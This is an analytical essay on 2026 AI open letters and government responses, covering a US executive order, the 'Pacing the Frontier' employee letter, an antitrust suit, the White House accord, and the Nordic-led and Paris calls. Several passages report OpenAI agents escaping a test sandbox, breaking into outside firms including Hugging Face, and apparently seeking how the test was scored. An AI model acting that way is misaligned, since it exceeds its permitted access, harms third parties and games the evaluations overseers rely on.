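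Two days later Kevin Hassett, Trump's top economic adviser, said companies might have to prove new models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* reported that his colleagues quickly contradicted him and he retreated. So when the allies' letter arrived, officials were already arguing about whether reviews should be compulsory, and those who wanted government approval were losing. Even officials who favoured testing had backed away from it, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*.

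Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the signing a few hours beforehand. He reportedly did so after David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Sacks, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, had been the White House "AI czar" until March and still advised the president. Trump said he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026).

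On 2 June he signed a scaled-back version in private. It gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to develop a classified method for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities and deciding which models the scheme would cover (McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). Developers could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence or permit (Alston Privacy's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*).

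The order is a commitment, the fourth of the five levels, but the letter deserves little credit for it, because drafting began before the letter arrived and the text got weaker afterward. One adviser seems to have had more influence than sixty allies. Pressure from Bannon's audience may have encouraged Trump to revive an order he had just dropped, though that is only a guess.

The government soon came closer to the allies' demand in another way. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. So although the administration had disclaimed licensing, it was deciding case by case which models the public could use, based on what the models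 could do. It had not published the rules that a system of approval would need.

### Asking Washington to leave something alone

The second letter concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Microsoft led the effort, and the signers included Nvidia, Amazon and Y Combinator, which had circulated a letter against California's SB 1047 two years earlier. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent any government ban or limit on such models on safety grounds.

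The companies argued that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open models let many more people look for weaknesses and fix them. The companies also defended distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it published its own position, calling for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but denying that it had ever wanted a ban on open-weight models.

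The signers had some reason to worry. Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) reported that on 14 July a senior official had left open the possibility of further executive action on open-source models because of concerns about China. But the administration had already taken the signers' side by the date on the letter. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that day that officials had spent the week defending open-weight models while accusing Moonshot, a Chinese company, of copying an Anthropic model. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, had written that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, which is nearly the companies' own argument.

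The letter can't have caused a position that officials had announced before it came out, although it may have made that position harder to abandon. Private persuasion is a more likely cause. The company Reflection AI had recently pitched the administration a framework for open models, and Meta alone spent $5.99 million on federal lobbying between April and June. The signers, like the opponents of SB 1047, also had the easier task because they only needed the government to do nothing.

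### An option to slow down later

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a closed environment during a cybersecurity test. They had reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Early reports said the agents were trying to get the test's answers. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that they mainly seemed to be trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

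*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came out a week later. Its signers, all employees of frontier AI companies, wrote that their industry might be close to automating AI research. Progress could then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, they warned. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical tools and forms of governance that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

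The signers did not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". This avoided the main weakness of the 2023 pause letter, many of whose signers did not want the pause they had requested. An official could more or less assume that the new signers wanted what they asked for.

But the demand is vague. The letter sets no deadline and doesn't describe the tools. These would presumably include ways for rivals to check that everyone had slowed down, and Nolan reports that some experts are thinking of something like nuclear arms control. As the letter is written, a government could fund one small research project and claim to be supporting such an effort.

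Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter was "softpedaling". He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that hack other companies, while some signers meant human extinction. The blogger thezvi quoted this criticism in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate, but thought it was the right choice because fewer people would have signed a blunter letter. The 2023 extinction statement had made the opposite compromise, naming the worst outcome but leaving out any request.

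### Whose letter was it?

The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Few of their colleagues signed. In an early count that thezvi reproduces, based on rough headcounts from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior researchers were much better represented than staff overall.

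Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. Anthropic linked it to its own research on AI systems that speed up AI development. OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta was divided. Its chief scientist signed the letter on the same day that Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026).

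Sam Altman then told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's language and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. His remark makes the letter look less like a staff revolt and more like part of a company's dealings with government. If the White House had agreed to the request, outsiders could not have known whether the signatures or Altman's conversations had persuaded it. Critics revived the charge that big laboratories use safety to keep out competitors.

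A former Microsoft executive, Steven Sinofsky, made a simpler objection: "It is their company. They could just stop." Paul Berg and his co-signers did stop in 1974, and asked the government for help at the same time. The AI employees had already argued that a company that stopped alone would merely fall behind. That answer is reasonable from an engineer but less convincing from a chief executive, who could at least offer to stop if named rivals did the same. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, partly conceded the point in a comment beside his signature, saying he wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

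The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. The letter calls for an international effort, which would leave the problem to diplomats rather than companies. Open-weight models make it harder to solve, because no government can recall a model once people have downloaded it. OpenAI nevertheless signed the open-weights letter too.

### "We can't pause"

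In September several AI leaders went further than the July letter and called for a slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", he said, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down together for the sake of safety. He thought the government would need to help, because US antitrust law bars competitors from making certain agreements that restrain competition. He wrote that officials need not join the companies' talks but should issue a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety.

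Sacks refused the next day. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the two companies to slow down but stop asking for a waiver "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed any government approval process, arguing that liability for faulty products would keep companies careful. If the companies did not want superintelligence, he wrote, the simplest course was to agree not to build it. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who had been a critic of the technology companies, also ruled out an exemption.

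Trump followed on 14 September, calling efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" and asking why industry leaders would want regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). He was responding to the newer calls, seven weeks after the July letter, but he was plainly also rejecting the letter's premise that the government should help companies jointly take steps that none would take alone.

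### An agreement made in public

A lawsuit filed within five days showed the legal risk in Sacks's suggestion that the companies agree among themselves. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain competition. They alleged that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that this made subscriptions worth less. They asked for triple damages and a court order.

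Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes an unusual complaint with no leaked emails or secret witnesses, because the alleged agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as the acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that he knew the plan was legally risky. They do not claim that the companies' fears are fake.

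They also trace the start of the coordination to the July letter, quoting its line about "intense competitive pressure". This looks like the weakest part of their case. They say they don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption, and the July signers were asking the government for something. The September statements are more awkward for the defendants, but a court would still have to decide whether several executives saying they like an idea amounts to an agreement to carry it out.

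Even a weak lawsuit could affect later letters, because company lawyers now have a good reason to tell employees not to sign anything that rival firms' staff are also signing. Before the lawsuit, the usual complaint was that prominent people risked nothing by signing.

### Self-policing

On 29 September Trump met AI executives at the White House and signed two documents. One was an executive order that told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). No letter had asked for this change in wording.

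The other was a one-page accord between the president and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to adopt strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them and set up a board committee to examine the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would watch over it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

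The companies made most of the commitments in the accord. It leaves open turning the steps into law "over time", but none of them concerns pacing. Outside audits are worth having if the auditors are free to report what they find. But OpenAI had worked against compulsory audits in Massachusetts and other states, according to Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios. Trump praised the executives' "tremendous self-policing", although his allies had told him in May not to rely on self-policing.

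During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington the week before, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. This was the nearest thing to the international effort that the July signers wanted, and the two governments could one day use the channel to discuss pacing. Trump played down the agreement, saying "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." Leaders of other countries showed more interest in pacing and reused some of the July letter's wording that September.

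The voluntary review that Trump had set up in June was hard to judge because the administration kept its terms secret. On 4 August officials told a handful of companies that they would not publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The same day a group of senators wrote to the administration asking for a "clear public framework", as Senator Warner's office (2026) announced. CBS News found on 10 September that the White House had still not released it, so the senators' letter had evidently been no more successful than the engineers' letter.

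In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. He had first mentioned a task force on 19 September, after a week of argument about slowing down AI. A month later, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reported that officials at the government's AI testing centre, supposedly an independent part of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to the White House. Both moves brought the government's AI work closer to the president, but neither gave anyone new power over the companies.

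Trump's own language softened a little. On the day of the accord he had promised not to support calls for "guardrails". In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The softening was at most the second level of effect, and he had partly reversed it within three weeks.

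### Three proposals in Congress

Congress has gone further on paper. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of them law as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- *The FRONTIER Act.* Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version on 23 July. It would have given the Commerce Department emergency powers over models that pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", and stopped states from passing some new laws on frontier AI. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws alone, but sets no binding federal safety standards.
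- *The MONITOR Act.* Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This is close to what Bannon and the other Trump allies requested in May.
- *The SAFE AI Act.* This discussion draft, which has one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also allow the government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

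The last of these is the closest match to the July letter in any American proposal. It goes further than the letter in one way, because the signers asked for tools and the draft would let the government use them. It is also narrower, because it would limit only American companies, and the signers said such a limit would not work without other countries.

The July letter could not have prompted Obernolte and Trahan's bill, which they introduced five days earlier and based on a framework they had already published. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, connected the letter with a proposed "kill-switch" bill, according to The Next Web. He found the letter useful, as California's privacy committee found three earlier letters useful in 2024, but that doesn't show he would have acted differently without it.

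### The letter or the break-in?

The break-in at Hugging Face is the most serious rival explanation for all of this. OpenAI disclosed it only a week before the July letter, so any official who became more worried about AI that summer had two new reasons. The break-in was the more frightening one because it had already happened and had victims, while the signers were warning about something that might happen.

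The break-in probably also helped the letter. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its own development afterwards. Someone who had hesitated to sign in June would have found it easier in late July. But the break-in may explain the number of signatures better than the letter's content. The worry was older, as Anthropic had already called for a global pause mechanism on 4 June, and the letter is about automated research and doesn't mention agents breaking into anything.

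The government's response helps separate the letter's influence from the break-in's. A response to the letter would probably include some work on verifying a slowdown or talks with other countries about pace, while a response to the break-in would probably address companies' internal controls and who pays when an AI system attacks an outsider. The September accord covers internal controls and audits, and the channel with China is for incidents. The SAFE AI Act addresses both concerns, since it would limit speed and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

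The administration finished its secret framework in August, soon after both events, but neither fully explains it, because the June order had already set a 60-day deadline for the technical work behind it. That order followed the alarm over Mythos. Twice in six months, a demonstration of what AI could do came before the administration's main steps, and both times the administration chose voluntary measures.

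Policy windows favour ready-made solutions, which may be why the July signers got so little despite good timing. Auditors and board committees already existed, and companies could promise them on a single page. The tools for pacing did not exist yet, which was what the signers were complaining about.

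## When heads of government sign: the September 2026 call

The AI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked a government to act. Eight weeks later, a group of governments published their own appeal. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched it on 21 September, at the start of the UN General Assembly's week of speeches by world leaders.

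The text, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), states that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". It makes three requests, each to a different audience:

- *Companies* should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
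- *Governments and regional organisations* should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
- *UN member states* should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution". It could set standards, make verification possible, and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

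It is odd that the leaders addressed the first request to companies, because only a government can make testing mandatory for a company that doesn't want it. The twenty governments wanted the companies' help in September, though people inside the companies had wanted help from Washington in July.

### Counting the countries

Reports disagree about how many countries signed, partly because the list stayed open. At the launch it had 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the week gives 22 countries, apparently by counting names. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), dated 22 September, gives 21 countries plus the Commission. A later count from the same week gives more than 27 heads of state and government.

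The first signers included Friedrich Merz of Germany, Mark Carney of Canada and Ursula von der Leyen, who had quoted the extinction statement three years earlier. The leaders of Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan also signed. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed for their countries.

By Stanciuc's count, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, though not all for the same reason. Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, which is roughly what the third request proposes. Britain's Andy Burnham wanted to broker his own agreement through the G20. France had asked the UN Security Council to take up AI and security, and seven weeks later it hosted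 a separate declaration.

Dawn's *UK, US, China sign safety pledge at AI summit* reported that the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. That text did not ask for mandatory tests or a new institution. The 2026 call is firmer, but the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, did not sign it. This may be the usual trade-off in such documents, since it is easier to agree on strong wording when the governments most likely to object are not taking part.

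### The same sentence with a different middle

One sentence in the call closely resembles one in the July letter. The table shows the two texts side by side, with these sentences in the first four rows.

| | *Pacing the Frontier*, July | The call, September |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "To realize AI's potential" | "To realise AI's potential" |
| Who | "industry, government, and society at large" | "industry, governments and society" |
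| What they must do | "may need the option to buy time" | "must act now" |
| Purpose | "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight" | "address these risks and strengthen oversight" (in the next sentence) |
| The danger | capabilities accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control" them | development "could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks" |
| Main request | tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" | testing, common standards, perhaps an institution |

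The call and the July letter begin with the same clause, list the same three groups in the same order, and then move from addressing risks to strengthening oversight. The shared wording is weak evidence of a link, because "realising AI's potential" is a stock phrase and almost every official document on AI mentions risks and oversight. The shared order is less likely to be a coincidence. Whoever drafted the call had probably read the July letter closely, or was working from notes by someone who had.

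That is still an inference, and nothing Støre or Stubb said in their launch statements confirms it. The call cites warnings from "leading scientists and executives" about the pace of development, a description that fits many of the July signers but also plenty of people who had spoken out separately. The two texts may also share a source. Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, points out that the call echoes Anthropic's proposal for a global AI body, and Anthropic had endorsed the July letter. An adviser who knew the company's thinking could have used the same phrases in the call without copying the letter.

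If the drafters did borrow the sentence, they kept its structure but changed its meaning. The employees thought society might need to buy time, while the leaders wrote that it must act now, which sounds more urgent but drops the idea of slowing down. The call also omits the letter's request for tools to pace development.

The proposed institution is the closest substitute, because a meeting of states when AI reaches a capability threshold would be a natural place to agree on a slowdown. But the leaders did not say who would set the thresholds or what the states could decide at the meeting.

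Støre seems to have liked the idea of pacing. In the press release accompanying the call, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), he said that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control. Stubb may have been less keen. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK quoted him as saying that the world could compete, cooperate or slow development down, and that cooperation was best. But in the Finnish release his third option is to "withdraw", so the difference may lie in the translation.

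One of the two organisers talked about pace on launch day, but the text he asked other leaders to sign included no request for it. Something similar happened in 2023, when Sunak quoted the word "extinction" in a speech but the word did not appear in the declaration from his summit.

The signers may have avoided asking for a slowdown because most of their countries have no frontier developer, so they would have been asking the United States and China for a sacrifice that neither had offered. The call also warns against "widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. A government that hopes to build its own AI industry might suspect that the leading countries would design any slowdown to protect their lead, although slower progress at the frontier would also make it easier to catch up.

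### What set Støre going

The wording of the call and the decision to launch it could have had different sources. The evidence about the decision is unusually direct, because Støre explained his reasons five days before the call came out.

Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), a report from the Norwegian news agency NTB, quotes Støre on the American company heads who had begun to warn about their own industry. He said the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced that they were losing control of their products. He found the AI warnings very thought-provoking and was now in close contact with colleagues abroad about how politicians should respond.

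Støre meant the September warnings from Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. NTB's report also mentions that more than 1,000 AI workers had signed an appeal to slow development, which overstates the letter, since its signers wanted the ability to slow down later. Støre does not refer to the letter in the interview. It may have helped indirectly, since Amodei had signed it and OpenAI had endorsed it, but by his own account Støre was responding to the three chief executives. Sunak had given much the same reason in 2023 for taking extinction seriously.

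Before it mentions the warnings, the call cites AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and gaining unauthorised access to real systems, which plainly refers to incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. So here too, the break-in could explain the call instead of the letter.

The requests also have an older source than the July letter. At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in June, attended by Trump and other leaders, Amodei and Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Canada agreed but nothing binding came of it. By mid-July Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for regulation. The three agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but not on the US government's role, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*.

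Støre and Stubb later made independent testing and an international body two of their main requests. They looked to the UN rather than the United States to create the body, an important change that was sensible given Trump's views. The July letter therefore played a small role. It probably supplied some phrases, but the companies' plans had already made the substance familiar, and the alarm of the companies' leaders prompted the timing.

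### Pacing at the United Nations

The idea that the call left out appeared elsewhere that week. On Monday 21 September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". On Tuesday, in his farewell address to world leaders as secretary-general, António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, according to Aguirre.

Of the official appeals that week, Guterres's came closest to the July letter, but the match is loose. The employees wanted governments to build particular tools, while "responsible pacing" could describe almost any speed the speaker approves of. The word "pacing" had also been in the news for days, because Amodei's essay of 12 September had started a public argument about slowing down, so Guterres could have used it without having read the letter.

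On Wednesday the Security Council heard from Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a victim of the July break-in. According to the Future of Life Institute, they asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. That summary includes nothing about pacing AI development, although Amodei had been urging a joint slowdown less than two weeks before. The executives' requests were much closer to the leaders' call than to the letter, and none of them would require companies to slow down.

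A Security Council meeting is a clear case of the third level of effect, a place on the agenda. But France's government had asked for it, and there is no sign that it did so because of the July letter. The United States is also a permanent member and can veto any resolution on the subject.

### The Paris Call

France's own declaration came on 9 November. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, and five of the six had already signed the September call. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, joined them, along with four civil society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. The declaration's text, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists the September call among the efforts that "laid the groundwork", along with the Seoul summit, the Security Council meeting and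 others.

The evidence that the September call had an effect is stronger than for most AI letters, because a later official text cites the call by name and five of the governments that signed it went further. However, the text cites it in a list of five, and Emmanuel Macron had been pursuing the subject without having signed the call, so he might well have held his meeting anyway.

The Paris signers made some promises that can be checked. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their model evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They also committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control.

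In a second commitment, the signers promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but only those that national authorities have established or recognised. This requires little of a company in a country whose authorities have not established any. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the most important authority is the American government, which did not sign and had chosen voluntary measures.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms, but that the declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk and requires outside testing only "where appropriate". Google, Meta and China did not sign. The French Center for AI Safety complained that the declaration was too weak. The center was one of the groups behind the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which had called for a working international agreement by the end of 2026.

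The signers list three areas of consensus: clear regulation, quick results on matters such as incident reporting, and rigorous evaluation. Pacing is not among them. The signers do want evaluation tools that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities", but this would require testers to work faster without asking developers to slow down.

The official copies of the statement differ on verification, which any slowdown would depend on. The French presidency's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists "verification" among the areas that urgently need results. The Canadian version omits it. According to Canada's page, the statement is still being updated, so the difference may be a slip between drafts, but it would be useful to know whether the signers agreed to work on verification.

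Two weeks later, on 23 November, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Neither the September call nor the Paris Call has a deadline, so his proposal is easier to test. But a secretary-general can only ask countries to act, and his term ends on 31 December, so someone else will hold the office when the year is up in November 2027.

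### Can a government sign for show?

On the evening of the September launch, an NRK interviewer asked Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what a call like this changes. He began, roughly translated, "You may well ask," then said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it had, because a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*).

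The charge of elite performativity is even more serious against a prime minister than against the lawmakers who signed ControlAI's statement, because a prime minister with a majority could propose a law and expect to pass it. Micaelsen answers that a Norwegian law would not reach the laboratories. That is true of training models, but less true of selling them in Norway.

The September call sets no deadline and gives its signers no specific duty. It offers no money, although giving every region access to expertise and trusted evaluations would be expensive. Its second request, the one addressed to governments, is for them to "further develop and coordinate" standards, which officials can claim to be doing at almost any time. Leaders also signed on quickly, which suggests that signing required little of them. Støre told the Wall Street Journal that he had texted Carney about the plan and had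 an answer within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in" (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*).

A leader may also sign quickly because he already agrees. Carney had proposed a "technology stability" body of his own and was discussing AI rules with Macron at about the same time. Signing still carried some political risk, because the leaders were publicly backing international controls that their most powerful ally opposed. Støre told the Journal that he heard the American president say only beating China mattered. Eight of the twenty countries belong to the European Union, whose AI Act already binds developers of general-purpose models, so for them the call adds to existing law rather than replacing it.

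On the five levels, the September call shows that AI risk was on the agenda of at least twenty governments. It is not a commitment, because a government could sign it, do nothing more and still keep its word. The Paris Call does just reach the fourth level, because its signers promised to publish test results. Whether they publish them will be better evidence of their sincerity than another declaration would be.

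The companies' behaviour provides little evidence that the September call influenced them. Eight days after it came out, several of their leaders signed the White House accord on internal controls and independent auditors, which overlaps with the call's first request. But they made the promise to Trump, who had rejected the whole approach. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, observes that the accord appoints no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions, which is far from the institution Støre and Stubb had in mind.

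The absence of the United States and China limits what any of these texts can do about the speed of development. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) had described the two countries as moving further apart before September. Because it involves both of them, their later agreement on a channel for AI incidents is more relevant to the pace of development than anything the twenty governments signed.

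The signers have one source of power that does not depend on Washington or Beijing, which is access to their own markets. Aguirre urged every country to license AI systems and to keep companies out of its market if they fail basic safety requirements. Germany, Canada, Spain and Australia together have many paying customers, so a threat to exclude untested models would give developers a reason to accept tests. The signers would also risk what British ministers feared, losing access to the best American models while their neighbours kept it. The call contains no such threat, which is probably one reason Carney needed only ten minutes.

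## Did later letters wear out, or did they widen the debate?

People had been publishing open letters about frontier AI for three and a half years when heads of government signed their own call in September 2026. One account is that this repetition caused statement fatigue, with each new letter getting less attention and less response. Another is that the letters gradually widened the Overton window, until politicians could propose things in late 2026 that would have sounded absurd in early 2023. Both could be true, since a letter that few people read may still add to the impression that respectable people are worried.

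### "Another day, another open letter"

Fast Company's June 2024 report on the Right to Warn letter listed several earlier letters, including one calling for an AI treaty, one defending copyright and one from a British industry body arguing that AI was a force for good. Margaret Mitchell said she had not signed some letters she agreed with, partly out of fatigue and partly because they were "blurring together". Andrew Brodsky, who studies workplace communication at the University of Texas, thought many would get lost because "people only have so much attention". By the summer of 2026 the complaint had become a joke, and a newsletter writer in sunshinefm's *suddenly everyone's discovered stationery* wondered whether all the signers had found the same shop.

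These impressions come from people who see many letters, and a minister may see far fewer. If fatigue is real, later letters should get fewer signatures, less public interest and slower replies from less senior officials, whoever signs them.

Signature counts have not fallen, and the 2025 superintelligence statement collected far more signatures than the pause letter. But these totals mostly reflect how many people the organisers can reach, and some letters were open only to small groups, such as employees of frontier AI companies.

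Search interest fits the fatigue claim better. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the 2023 statement came out, and no later letter had matched that peak when Trippenbach and colleagues studied the data in 2025. A count of news stories per letter, adjusted for the overall growth in AI coverage, would be more informative, but nobody seems to have published one.

Official responses to the letters did not decline steadily. The White House press secretary answered questions about the pause letter a day after its release, and Rishi Sunak responded to the extinction statement within the week. The two 2025 calls don't seem to have drawn such a quick reply from anyone that senior. But the July 2026 letter from AI company employees drew a stronger response. A congressman connected it with a bill, and eight weeks later the leaders of twenty countries signed a text that probably borrowed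 some of the letter's phrasing. If repetition were the main problem, this letter should have drawn a weaker response than the 2025 calls. Its signers were unusually well informed, and it came out a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.

The most direct measurement of fatigue comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which surveyed people at Nate Soares's Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from about 51% to 57%.

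The size of the change depended on how much people had already heard:

| Previous exposure to the argument | People | Average change in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 points |

The groups began with similar estimates, so greater initial alarm does not explain why those who knew the argument well did not change theirs. Fatigue would produce roughly this pattern, in which the argument still persuades newcomers but has little effect on people who have heard it before. Most officials who work on AI had presumably heard it many times by 2026.

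The study has obvious weaknesses. The audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, the speaker co-wrote the study, and only two of the ten experts changed their answers. An hour of argument and questions is also very different from a short signed letter. Still, the result suggests that campaigners should worry less about the number of letters than about whether a new one reaches new people.

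### Sixteen eminent signers and a quiet reception

The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, published the declaration *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* on 27 March 2026. Its sixteen signers included former presidents of Colombia, Ireland and Mongolia and former prime ministers of Norway and New Zealand. Several signers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Maria Ressa, had signed or campaigned for earlier AI letters.

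Few lists of signatories this short have been so distinguished, but there is little sign that any government responded to the letter. The Kenyan outlet Citizen Digital's *Former presidents, Nobel Laureate and global AI experts urge governments to act* (2026) reported it five days later. Kenya had a particular interest because its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, was one of the sixteen signatories. According to KBC's *Experts, leaders demand urgent governments action to prevent AI crisis*, he wrote on social media that he was "privileged and humbled" to have co-signed, which is a public statement by an official but hardly a government reply.

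Norway and Kenya both joined the call by heads of government that September, and one of the Elders who signed, Gro Harlem Brundtland, is a former Norwegian prime minister. She or Thigo may have helped make the two governments more receptive. But Jonas Gahr Støre said warnings from the heads of American companies had prompted him to launch the call.

The declaration may have had a quiet reception because it was competing for attention with similar texts. It was at least the third that month. The coalition that ran from Steve Bannon to labour unions had announced its principles on 4 March, and Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported the news in Pakistan the next day. On 16 March another group of experts asked for a special session of the UN General Assembly on artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), according to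 Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026).

The text itself is an equally good explanation. It calls for governments to manage AI "with an urgency that reflects both scientific evidence and public concern" and for a more inclusive global dialogue. The UN was already planning its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for July, so a minister who wanted to comply would have had nothing new to do.

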